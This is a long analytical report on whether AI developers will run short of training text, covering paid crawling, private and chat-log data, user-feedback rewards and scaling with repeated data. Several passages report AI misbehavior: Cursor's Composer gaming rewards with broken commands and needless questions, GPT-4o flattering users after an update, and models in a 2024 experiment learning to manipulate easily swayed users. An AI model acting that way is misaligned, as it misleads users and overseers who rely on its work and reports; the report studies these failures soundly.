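Individual contracts are impractical for millions of small sites, so Cloudflare launched pay-per-crawl in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server returns a price with code 402 ("payment required"), and the crawler can pay or leave. In July 2026, Cloudflare opened a waiting list for a broader version that would let customers charge for any page or dataset behind Cloudflare (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*).

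The largest AI companies could afford the total cost, though it would be high for a university. A page in Common Crawl has about 1,750 tokens, so 30 trillion tokens would take about 17 billion pages. If every site charged one cent a page, the developer would pay $170 million. But filters typically keep only 10 to 40 percent of web text, and the developer has to pay for a page before checking its quality, so 30 trillion tokens of filtered text would cost between $430 million and $1.7 billion.

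So far, few sites ask for payment. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* reports that 3.9 percent of denials were requests for money and 82 percent were plain refusals. Cloudflare also plans to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer, according to *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026).

### Researchers and archives

Blocking also shuts out people who study the web, although publishers rarely intend to stop them. Some site owners block all crawlers because listing every AI company is too much work. Others block Common Crawl or the Internet Archive so that AI companies cannot get their text through them. Longpre and colleagues note that more than 10,000 research articles have reportedly cited Common Crawl, many of them unrelated to AI.

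Network defenses cause similar losses. In *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), four automated browser setups visited 10,000 websites and were blocked from 7 to 15 percent of them. The losses depended on which company handled a site's traffic, so researchers cannot correct for them simply by sampling more popular or less popular sites. Most published studies of this kind do not report how many sites they lost.

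Longpre told Nature in 2024 that paid deals would hurt academics most, because they don't have much money. Developers of open models face the same problem. A company that collected web text before 2023 and can pay for new text has an advantage over anyone starting now. OpenAI told the magazine that it uses public data, non-public data from partnerships, synthetic data and data from human trainers.

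### Commissioned data

AI companies are spending more on human trainers. They hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts, usually through specialized vendors, to write difficult problems, example answers and grading rules. Much of this material is used for reinforcement learning.

In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will DePue (2026) estimates that AI companies pay data vendors about $7 billion a year, not counting internal projects. DePue expects spending on data to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require it to nearly double every year, but does not show the calculation behind either number. DePue argues that the free public web is running out, so developers will have to pay for knowledge that companies hold privately or that experts have never written down. As evidence, DePue cites the vendor Mercor, which is three years old and rumored to have $2 billion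 in revenue. The rumor suggests strong demand today but is weak evidence that spending will grow fourteenfold.

Current spending buys few tokens. If the entire $7 billion went to experts who each earned $50 and wrote 1,000 words an hour, they would produce about 175 billion tokens a year, or 0.6 percent of a 30-trillion-token dataset. At the same rates, $100 billion would buy 2.5 trillion tokens.

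Villalobos and colleagues' ten million typists, meant to replace web text in bulk, would write 70 trillion words a year in about 29 billion hours of work. DePue's $100 billion would pay them only $3.40 an hour. At $15 an hour, they would cost around $440 billion, or about $5,000 per million tokens, which is close to the estimated yearly price per million tokens of News Corp's archive. This estimate also assumes that people can compose useful text as fast as they can type, every day of the year. Commissioned writing is therefore far too expensive to replace the web, and developers buy it for problems and subjects that the web covers poorly.

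## Private and company-held text

Most of what people write stays off the public web, in posts on closed social platforms, private messages, email, and the records of companies, hospitals and governments. The next section covers conversations with chatbots, which are also private. In an appendix to their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text the posts, messages and email contain, but not the records. Several of their calculations contain errors.

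### Social platforms

For each platform, they multiplied the number of posts and comments by an average length. Facebook's three billion users each make one post of 60 tokens and five comments of 26 tokens a month:

3 billion × 12 × (60 + 5 × 26) ≈ 6.8 trillion tokens a year

The paper's figure is 10 trillion. The other three platforms have the same problem.

| Platform | Published total (trillion tokens a year) | Total from the printed inputs | Total if the printed lengths are too short |
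|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 10 | 6.8 | 10.7 |
| Twitter (now X) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Reddit | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

The cause may be a conversion error that appears in their estimate for messaging. Converting words to tokens means dividing by 0.8, but they multiplied, so an average of 5.66 words per message became 4.5 tokens instead of 7.1. If they made the same mistake with posts, the true lengths are 1.56 times the printed ones (1/0.8²). With this correction, shown in the last column of the table, Facebook and Twitter come close to the published totals. Instagram does too if its "100 million" posts a year are really posts a day, as the printed rate of 66,000 a minute implies.

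The total calculated for Reddit is still ten times lower than the published one, so the paper's daily counts of posts and comments may each be missing a zero. Reddit's own counts from 2024 support this, since at the corrected lengths of 75 tokens per post and 33 per comment they give about 600 billion tokens, the same as the published total. The errors are therefore probably in the printed inputs rather than the published totals.

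Over about ten years, the four platforms have accumulated about 125 trillion tokens, 100 trillion of them on Facebook. To estimate the total for all closed platforms, Villalobos and colleagues divided each platform's total by its share of web traffic. The estimates ranged from 140 trillion for Reddit to 3,000 trillion for Facebook, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion. If the printed inputs were right after all, the mean would be about 250 trillion.

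The 760 trillion token estimate double-counts some text, which is a bigger flaw than the arithmetic. Dividing by a share of all web traffic gives an estimate for all websites, including those that search engines list, so the figure partly repeats the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web. Closed platforms probably hold between 125 and 760 trillion tokens.

### Messages and email

Meta's messaging apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020. The published estimate of 165 trillion tokens a year is based on 4.5 tokens per message. With the corrected figure of 7.1 tokens, the total is 258 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues put the accumulated stock at over 1,000 trillion tokens, or about six years of messages, and the correction raises this to about 1,600 trillion. Rival apps such as WeChat would add more.

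For email, they started from about 100 trillion messages a year and supposed that a tenth were unique, with 50 words each:

100 trillion × 0.1 × 50 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 625 trillion tokens

The conversion is correct this time, but the result covers only one year of email, and they compared it with stocks that took many years to build up. Ten years of email would come to 6,250 trillion tokens, more than all the other sources combined. However, the assumption that a tenth of emails are unique looks too generous. It implies 30 billion original emails a day, or six from each of the world's roughly five billion internet users. If the true share is 1 percent, ten years of email hold 625 trillion tokens, and the published figure happens to be about right.

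### Records of companies, hospitals and governments

Nobody has published a good estimate of the text in institutional records, but hospitals offer a starting point. In 2022, Xi Yang and colleagues at the University of Florida trained a medical model, GatorTron, on 82 billion words of notes about roughly 2.5 million of the university's patients. That is about 41,000 tokens per patient, so similar records for a billion patients would contain about 41 trillion tokens, as much as the highest estimate for all the world's books. Much of that text would be repetition, since Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues found in 2022 that half of the text in one US health system's notes was copied from earlier notes.

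Companies also hold contracts, manuals, internal reports and chat logs, and governments hold case files and correspondence. These collections could be larger than those held by hospitals, but any number would be a guess.

### Why all of it buys so little time

Villalobos and colleagues rounded their estimates for the indexed web, closed platforms and messages to 1,000 trillion tokens each. With those figures, adding private text would triple the stock, which they say would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. The earlier formula gives a delay of 1.3 years if datasets grow 2.4-fold each year and 1.6 years if they double each year. The table repeats the calculation with 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web and their unrounded estimates for the other sources.

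| Text added to the indexed web | Total (trillion tokens) | Delay at 2.4-fold growth (years) | Delay at twofold growth (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed platforms | 1,270 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Closed platforms and messages, as published | 2,270 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Closed platforms and messages, corrected | 2,870 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus ten years of email as published | 9,120 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

Correcting the message length adds about three months to the delay. Only email could change the delay much, and the estimate for email is the least reliable. All these estimates also rest on the assumption that private text is as useful as web text. If private text passed quality filters only half as often, the corrected delay would fall from 2.0 years to 1.4.

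### Obstacles to using it

No developer could collect more than a fraction of private and company-held text, because rival companies each own part of it. Facebook and Instagram together hold about 108 trillion tokens. If 20 percent of that passed the filters, Meta could add 22 trillion tokens to the filtered web's 100 trillion, which would delay exhaustion by less than three months. The text on X would delay it by about two weeks for X's owner.

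Twenty percent may be optimistic. Villalobos and colleagues think social media text is probably of much lower quality than web text, and they found little documentation of message quality. A typical message has seven tokens and makes sense only to people who know what came before it. Such text might help a model write casually, but the model would learn little about chemistry or law from it.

Privacy is the most serious objection. The people who wrote these messages did not expect a company to train on them, and consent from one person in a conversation does not cover the others. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that even Meta cannot read them. European Union data protection law requires a legal basis for each use of personal data and sets stricter rules for subjects such as health.

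Models can also repeat what they were trained on. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text, including one person's name, postal address, email address and phone number. Those details were already on the public web, but a model trained on private email could reveal details that weren't. Removing names before training is only a partial remedy, since a rare illness and a home town may be enough to identify someone. Memorization increases with repetition, so training for several epochs is riskier with private text than with public text.

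### Meta's use of public posts

Developers have already used public social media posts on a large scale. Meta has trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts and comments that adults have made since 2007. It says it excludes private messages between friends and family.

In June 2024, Meta postponed plans to train AI on posts from the European Union, after the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries and Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the company to wait. Meta went ahead in May 2025, relying on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires no consent but gives people a right to object. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused in a preliminary ruling a few days before the training began.

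X had less success. After the Irish regulator took it to court in 2024, the company agreed not to train its Grok models on European posts it had collected that summer. The Cologne ruling suggests that companies can train on public posts in Europe if people can object, but it offers little support for using private messages or email.

### The case for company records

Counting tokens may understate the value of private records. DePue argues that models do worst in fields the web covers poorly, and expects that they would be as good at accounting, medicine and law as they are at programming if they had equally good data. On this view, more efficient training cannot solve the problem, because no method can extract a fact or procedure that nobody published. DePue also thinks small additions of data can become more valuable as models improve, since a dataset that takes a system from 99 to 100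 percent of a job may allow it to do the job alone.

This argument seems right about specialist skills. GatorTron's developers turned to hospital notes because public text contains few of them. But the argument doesn't show that company records could replace the web in pretraining, and DePue's evidence is mostly the pattern of what current models do badly. Other explanations fit that pattern too. Programming, for example, also has tests that can check a model's work automatically.

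Trask and Strahm make a much larger claim in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, a proposal for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They say the world has digitized 180 to 200 zettabytes of data, while the largest training sets they found are around 180 terabytes. That gap is a billionfold, not the millionfold in their title, but it is a poor measure of unused training text. Even 10,000 trillion tokens of text would take up only 0.04 exabytes, less than a millionth of 180 zettabytes. Nearly all the rest must be video, sensor readings, backups and other copies. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) cite a similar total of 182 zettabytes for 2025 in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* and attribute 44 percent of it to connected devices such as sensors.

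Trask and Strahm are more convincing about why owners refuse to share. Every buyer of data gets a copy and can then compete with the seller by passing it on or selling what they learned from it. Hospitals and banks also lose control over how others use the data. A reader of DePue's essay added that firms with scarce knowledge will insist that AI providers delete their data after use, and will change providers if they suspect the data was kept. The reader proposed instead a model that keeps learning inside each company and sends nothing back to its developer.

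### Training without handing over the text

Trask and Strahm want AI systems in which owners control which answers their data supports and receive payment each time. One way is to keep the documents outside the model and look them up when they are relevant to a question. Another is to give each owner a separate expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The Allen Institute for AI tried this in 2025 with FlexOlmo, where each owner trains an expert on its own computers and shares only the parameters. Adding these experts raised the public model's scores by an average of 41 percent, and an owner could later withdraw its expert. However, the test used stand-ins for private data, so it did not show whether real owners would take part.

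In federated training, each participant trains a copy of the model on local data and sends back only its parameter changes, which a central server averages. Slow connections are less of an obstacle than they once were. In 2023, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, although its models had at most 400 million parameters.

Shen and colleagues propose extending this to phones. They estimate that smartphones produced 33.1 exabytes of data in five years, but they simply assume one gigabyte per device. Someone who typed 1,000 words a day would produce about two megabytes of text a year, so text is at most a tiny part of that gigabyte. They also calculate that 60,723 phones could match the 2,048 chips used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the lower numerical precision common in training, those chips are about 17 times faster than the calculation assumes,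 so matching them would take about a million phones unless phones also ran faster at that precision. A phone also has far too little memory for a model of that size.

Parameter changes can reveal training text, so federated training needs further protection. Confidential computing processes encrypted data inside a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's operator cannot read. Trask and Strahm compare the overhead of such privacy technologies to that of encrypting ordinary web traffic, but give no measurements. In 2025, Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California measured how much confidential computing slowed training on four Nvidia H100 chips. Each training step took eight times as long on average, and up to 42 times as long for some models, because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent one another. Newer chips can encrypt these connections in hardware, which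 should reduce the slowdown considerably.

Training on a sealed chip doesn't stop the finished model from reproducing text it was trained on. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise during training so that no single passage can change the model much. Google used it for VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters released in September 2025, and found no detectable memorization. But VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, which is a very large loss for a developer who wants private text in order to build a better model.

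### State programs

Governments can open their own records and press companies to share theirs. China has published a final plan to expand the supply of training data in fields such as manufacturing, finance and healthcare by 2028. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) reported the plan's goals correctly in June 2026 but called it a draft. The draft had appeared in April.

That draft, the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), would have agencies build datasets from public records and encourage leading companies to open theirs to the rest of their industry. It also calls for privacy-preserving computing, paid data markets and somewhat broader fair use under copyright. Its language is mostly encouragement, and it sets no target in tokens. Trivium China's *NDA’s sectoral AI datasets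 plan gets less ambitious* (2026) reports that the final version was weaker, apparently because officials were struggling with intellectual property. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026), a summary of the final version, confirms the 2028 deadline for datasets that companies have tested in practice.

By the end of June, China had about 120,000 datasets totaling 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). If it were all plain text, that would be nearly 400,000 trillion tokens, almost 800 times as many as the indexed web contains, so the great majority must be images, scans, sensor readings and other data. In October, the government opened a state-owned company to develop data resources and support AI, with telecom and electricity companies among its founders (China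 Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026)).

These datasets may help Chinese companies build specialized models and robots, but nothing published so far shows that they contain much new text for pretraining. A national platform is to gather data from across government agencies, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Databases Centralized for AI Development* warns that the police and the social credit system will also use the datasets.

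The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Data Crunch* proposes a "U.S. Data Accelerator" to prepare federal data for AI developers. Training on federal records would avoid much of the copyright litigation, since US government works generally have no copyright. But files about individuals would raise the same privacy problems as hospital notes.

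## Conversations with AI products as training data

AI companies hold a large private collection of conversations between people and their products. Each company stores its own chat logs, while email and messages between people belong to many different firms. The chat logs also record how well the company's model performed.

### How much users write

No company publishes a token count for its users' messages, but multiplying users, messages and tokens gives a rough one. In mid-2025, more than 700 million people a week used ChatGPT and sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article on a study by OpenAI, Harvard and Duke researchers. That is about 3.6 messages a day for each weekly user. OpenAI has disclosed no newer message count, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT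 Statistics for 2026*. The number of weekly users had passed 1.2 billion by December 2026, as DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports. At the same rate per user:

1.2 billion users × 3.6 messages × 365 days ≈ 1.6 trillion messages a year

The length of a message is much less certain. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports average message lengths for each product, based on 142,808 conversations that people had shared through public links. It also lists averages for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a website for testing chatbots. The table applies three of these averages to ChatGPT's 1.6 trillion messages.

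| Source of the averages | Tokens per user message | Tokens per reply | Users' text (trillion tokens a year) | Replies (trillion tokens a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Perplexity chats | 33 | 573 | 50 | 900 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 70 | 216 | 110 | 340 |
| Shared ChatGPT chats | 142 | 1,230 | 220 | 1,900 |

The last row implies an average of about 400 words a day per weekly user, which is more than most people would type. A few very long messages raise the average, and users probably pasted most of the text in them from articles, emails or code. The first row implies about 95 words a day, which people could plausibly type. People therefore probably type around 50 trillion tokens a year into ChatGPT and perhaps paste in at least as much.

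Using WildChat, a public collection of chats from a free ChatGPT service, would give a far higher total because its user messages average nearly 2,000 tokens. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes of templated, non-conversational use in the dataset's later months, so this average is a poor estimate of the length of ordinary users' messages.

The 4.3 billion messages a day assumed above could also be too low. Adam Fry of OpenAI said that ChatGPT gets about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Google says it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so ChatGPT would get about 2.7 billion such queries a day. In Yan and colleagues' sample, 34 percent of ChatGPT messages were requests for information. If that share holds for all users, they send about 8 billion messages a day, nearly twice the assumed number. OpenAI's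 *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up.

Other products add to the total. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), but Google gives no message count. If all other chatbots together matched ChatGPT, people would type about 100 trillion tokens a year into them, four times what the indexed web gains in a year.

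### How much the models write

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2024 that the company's models generated 100 billion words a day (46 trillion tokens a year), according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Generating About 100 Billion Words Per Day* (2024). He put the output of all people on Earth at 1,000 times as much. By the estimates in the table, ChatGPT's replies alone now total 7 to 40 times OpenAI's early 2024 output. A leading AI company's output was around 10 trillion tokens a day, or 80 times OpenAI's early 2024 figure, according to a December 2025 remark quoted in *Output per frontier AI model*.

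Figures for total traffic are larger still, but they are a poor measure of human writing. Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to a compilation by Thompson (2026). Much of this traffic comes from Google's own Search and Workspace products, as *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* (O'Shei, 2026) points out about a similar figure. AI agents inflate the total further because they process the same files again at each step. Thompson lists one OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. A person typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day could write about 720,000 tokens in that time.

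### What logs contain besides text

Conversation logs record what someone wanted, what the model did and how the person reacted, while a web page usually contains only a finished text. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) examined the first 1,000 conversations with more than one exchange in each of two datasets, and found user feedback in 454 from one and 485 from the other. At least half of all conversations in those datasets have only one exchange, so at most about a quarter of the total contain feedback.

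Developers can also judge whether a conversation succeeded when the user gives no feedback. Yan and colleagues used a small model to list what each user wanted and check whether the chatbot had delivered it. By this measure, ChatGPT fully met 83 percent of requests and Perplexity 67 percent. The small model's verdicts matched those of human judges 87 percent of the time, which is accurate enough to find likely failures for training but not to compare products closely.

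In specialist work, the rest of a conversation can show what the model should have done earlier. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes an assistant that asks about symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. Its developers trained it on past consultations, rewarding it for raising topics, such as allergies, that the human expert went on to ask about. The assistant now serves thousands of people a day.

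Coding tools get the clearest signals because they can record whether a programmer accepted an edit, whether the tests passed and whether the code was still there later.

### Turning a reaction into training data

Suppose a user asks for a list of battles in order of date, and the model sorts them alphabetically. The user complains, and the model's second list is correct. A developer can delete the complaint and pair the original request with the second list to make an ordinary training example. The developer can also keep both lists and train the model to prefer the second. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used comments from users in a similar way to improve unsatisfactory answers, and reported clear gains on reasoning and other tasks. Its models learned from a fixed set of old conversations, so the experiment did not test continuous learning from live users.

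A click can serve as a reward without any written comment. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to open-source training software, sets out the steps for a tool that completes code:

1. The model suggests a completion.
2. If the user presses Tab within ten seconds, the tool reports that the user accepted it. Otherwise it reports a rejection.
3. The training software makes accepted completions more likely and rejected ones less likely.
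4. The updated model goes back to users and collects new reactions.

The size of the rewards affects what the model learns. In September 2025, the coding company Cursor described a scheme that gave its completion model 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

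The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor reported that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, turns them into rewards and releases a new version, all within about five hours. The short cycle matters because a reaction to an old version may concern mistakes that the current one no longer makes. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept Composer's edits 2.28 percent more often, sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3 percent less. These gains are useful but modest, and Cursor has a commercial interest in reporting them.

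Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work, by issuing broken commands and by asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. A developer can prevent the first behavior by counting a broken command as a failure. The second is harder to prevent, because a question is sometimes the right response.

### When users reward flattery

Users' approval is a weaker training signal than working code because people can approve of answers that are bad for them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon noticed that it praised poor ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

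OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small group of users had gone well, and the company had no specific test for flattery. The trial could not have caught the problem, because it measured the same user approval that had helped cause it. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

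A controlled experiment also supports this. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models to please simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. The manipulation would hardly show in an average satisfaction score.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) notes that ordinary feedback can also be wrong, missing or reduced to a score with no explanation. Developers therefore need other sources of reward, such as tests and expert judgments, alongside users' reactions.

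### What developers allow themselves to use

Anthropic long said that it did not train on consumer chats by default. In August 2025, it asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training, with the switch already set to "on". The change covered new and resumed conversations, including coding sessions, and users had until October 8 to decide. The table gives the main terms of three large developers as of late 2025.

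| Developer | Consumer chats | How to refuse | Business products and paid API | Retention of consumer chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains by default | Change a setting or use temporary chats | No training by default | Until deletion, then usually up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Trains if the switch stays on | Change a setting | No training by default | Up to 5 years with permission, 30 days without |
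| Google (Gemini) | Trains by default for adults | Turn off activity or use temporary chats | No training by default | 18 months by default, up to 3 years for chats that staff review |

Companies often revise these terms, and some may have changed during 2026. The terms also have exceptions. For example, OpenAI said it might train on a whole conversation if the user rated an answer in it, even if that user had opted out.

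No developer has published how many users opt out of having their chats used for training. Most people leave default settings alone, so the companies can probably use most consumer chats, but they may not train on all of that text. Business customers are a bigger gap in the supply, since their accounts probably contain much of the unpublished specialist material.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they would not post online. *Trust No Bot* (2024) analyzed WildChat conversations and found personally identifying details in 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of code-editing requests. Users may not have noticed they were sharing these details. The paper also found discussions of sensitive subjects, such as drug use, that software for removing names would miss. The WildChat service was free, which may have attracted more sensitive requests, so these rates may not hold for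 ordinary ChatGPT users.

If a setting that allows training on chats is on by default, leaving it on is weak evidence that a user agreed, and even weaker evidence that a colleague whose email the user pasted in did. Courts can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*' lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. The requirement to preserve new chats ended in September.

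### The advantage of a large product

Outsiders have almost none of this data. User messages in *ShareChat* total about 90 million tokens, roughly what ChatGPT's users type in a minute. DePue argues that models have seemed alike because they were trained on much the same internet data, and that exclusive data will make them diverge. On this view, more users generate more feedback, which improves the model and attracts more users.

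The benefit of having more users probably levels off for common tasks. A company with 100 times as many users can measure an average preference only ten times as precisely, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Having more users helps more with rare tasks, for which a smaller company might have no examples.

### Can logs replace web text?

The volume of these conversations looks large enough to matter. If a fifth of the text that users type or paste into ChatGPT each year passed quality filters, OpenAI would gain 10 to 44 trillion tokens a year. Adding one year of that text to the filtered web's 100 trillion tokens would delay the exhaustion of the stock by one to five months, if training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year.

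The content of chat logs is less suitable as training data, because people who ask for information usually don't have it, and millions of them ask the same questions. Most of the facts in a log are in the replies, which the model generated from what it learned in training. Those replies are synthetic data, useful mainly where a user's reaction or a test helps separate good answers from bad. Documents that users paste in may contain new facts, but they raise the most serious privacy and copyright problems. No one has published an experiment that pretrained a large model mainly on chat logs.

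Feedback adds only a small amount of information. A verdict of "accept" or "reject" carries at most one bit, while a token of new text carries about three bits for a well-trained model. Even if all of ChatGPT's 1.6 trillion yearly messages came with a verdict, the total would be at most the information in about half a trillion tokens. This information is unusually useful because it concerns the model's own mistakes, but a model must already be competent to learn much from it.

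Cursor's own models depend on both kinds of data. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had pretrained on about 30 trillion tokens of text and images. Cursor and SpaceXAI are combining their data to train a much larger successor from scratch, with ten times as much compute.

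## Whether a shortage of data will stop pretraining from scaling

Developers plan ever larger pretraining runs because more compute has so far produced better models. Some researchers expect this scaling to end because companies will be able to buy more chips but won't find enough new data to train on. They often call the expected limit the data wall.

### The claim

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He said pretraining as we know it will "unquestionably end" because compute keeps growing while "we have but one internet". According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had hit "peak data". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI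 chief scientist* quotes him as saying "now we've run out", which goes further than the transcript. According to a news report reposted by Low (2024), he also thought existing data could still take AI further. A month before the talk, he had told Reuters that scaling had plateaued, according to the essay *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*.

In 2026, DePue argued that training was entering a "data-limited regime". According to DePue, the public web holds only about 300 trillion useful tokens, developers are running short of hard tasks for reinforcement learning, and research on data efficiency is too slow and unpredictable to rely on.

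Growth rates support the claim that a shortage of data will stop pretraining from scaling. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, the largest runs need 2.2 times as much text each year as the year before, while the web grows by at most about 10 percent.

A "data wall" could mean that developers stop doing larger training runs, that each tenfold increase in compute improves models less than the one before, or that models keep improving just as fast but cost more to train. Sutskever's words suggest that the runs will end. DePue expects progress to continue at a higher cost, with companies spending heavily on data.

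### How much compute a fixed corpus supports

At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D². Suppose a developer has 50 trillion unique tokens, the low end of the estimate for the filtered web, and trains on them for five epochs:

0.3 × (250 × 10¹²)² ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The model would have 12.5 trillion parameters. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain, so this corpus would support a run 14 times as large. The largest run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the corpus would support a run 38 times as large as that. Epoch AI's figure is uncertain because it is based on vague public statements from xAI, Grok's developer.

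The answer changes greatly if the model is a sparse mixture of experts, which needs more tokens per active parameter. Nesov uses the higher ratios below.

| Tokens per active parameter | Compute supported (FLOP) | Compared with Nesov's estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 14 times |
| 40 (dense, Llama 3.1) | 9.4 × 10²⁷ | 7 times |
| 120 (one in eight experts) | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 times |
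| 240 (about one in 30 experts) | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 times |

A developer who wants very sparse models may therefore be almost unable to scale pretraining further with 50 trillion tokens. Doubling the corpus would quadruple every figure in the table.

Past this limit, a developer can still use more compute to train a larger model. The Chinchilla equation gives a rough estimate of how much that helps. If both exponents are one-third, which is close to the fitted values, then in a compute-optimal run the loss from having too few parameters equals the loss from having too little text. Adding parameters but no text reduces only the first of these losses, so it can remove at most half of their combined total.

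| Extra compute | Avoidable loss remaining if text grows too | If only the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 68% | 73% |
| 100 times | 46% | 61% |
| 1,000 times | 32% | 55% |

The first tenfold increase in compute loses little without new text. A developer could match the 68 percent by using 21 times as much compute instead of 10. But no amount of compute could match the 46 percent, because the last column never falls below half. On this calculation, a shortage first raises the compute needed for a given gain and later makes the gains smaller, with no sudden stop. The calculation is optimistic in that it ignores the tendency of large models to memorize repeated text.

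### Larger models on repeated text

A developer who has a fixed compute budget and too little text has to trade model size against epochs. If a compute-optimal run needs k times as much unique text as the developer has, and the model is m times the compute-optimal size, the budget allows k/m epochs. With a 25-fold shortage, the developer can train a model of the compute-optimal size for 25 epochs, one five times that size for five epochs, or one 25 times that size for one epoch.

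Nesov read a May 2026 paper, almost certainly the one by Lovelace and colleagues, as favoring the middle option. Lovelace and colleagues used their equation with an overfitting penalty to choose a model size and number of epochs for several budgets, then trained those models. The table compares their choices under strong weight decay with a compute-optimal run at 20 tokens per parameter. The last column gives the result with ordinary weight decay, for which the equation chose a different model.

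| Unique tokens (million) | Compute (FLOP) | Shortage of text | Model size compared with normal | Epochs | Perplexity | Perplexity with ordinary weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 16-fold | 2.7 times | 6 | 21.66 | 22.91 |
| 250 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23-fold | 3.5 times | 6 | 20.34 | 23.13 |
| 500 | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 12-fold | 2.9 times | 4 | 18.75 | 18.52 |
| 500 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 20-fold | 5 times | 4 | 16.65 | 18.16 |

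The two rows with the largest shortages are close to Nesov's split of five and five. They do not prove that this split is best, because the table has only one split per budget under strong weight decay. Under ordinary weight decay, the choices of Lovelace and colleagues did better than those of two older equations, which recommended smaller models and more epochs. All these experiments were tiny. The run of 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the earlier example uses about two billion times as much compute as a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

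The table also shows how much the training recipe matters. With 250 million unique tokens, doubling the compute made the model slightly worse under ordinary weight decay but clearly better under strong weight decay.

Chai and Xiong found a stricter limit. By their equation, when the amount of unique text is fixed, model size and epochs should both grow roughly with the square root of compute, up to five or six epochs. Beyond that, using more compute in any way raised the predicted loss. For 500 million unique tokens, the best model had 164 million parameters and took about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Yet Lovelace and colleagues were still improving models on the same amount of text at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than ten times as much compute. The two teams used different text and settings, but much of the difference is probably because Chai and Xiong kept one training recipe throughout.

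Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, also predict a largest useful model. In their equation, a model that has trained for as long as it likes still loses accuracy for two reasons:

a/N^α + c × N^γ/U^δ

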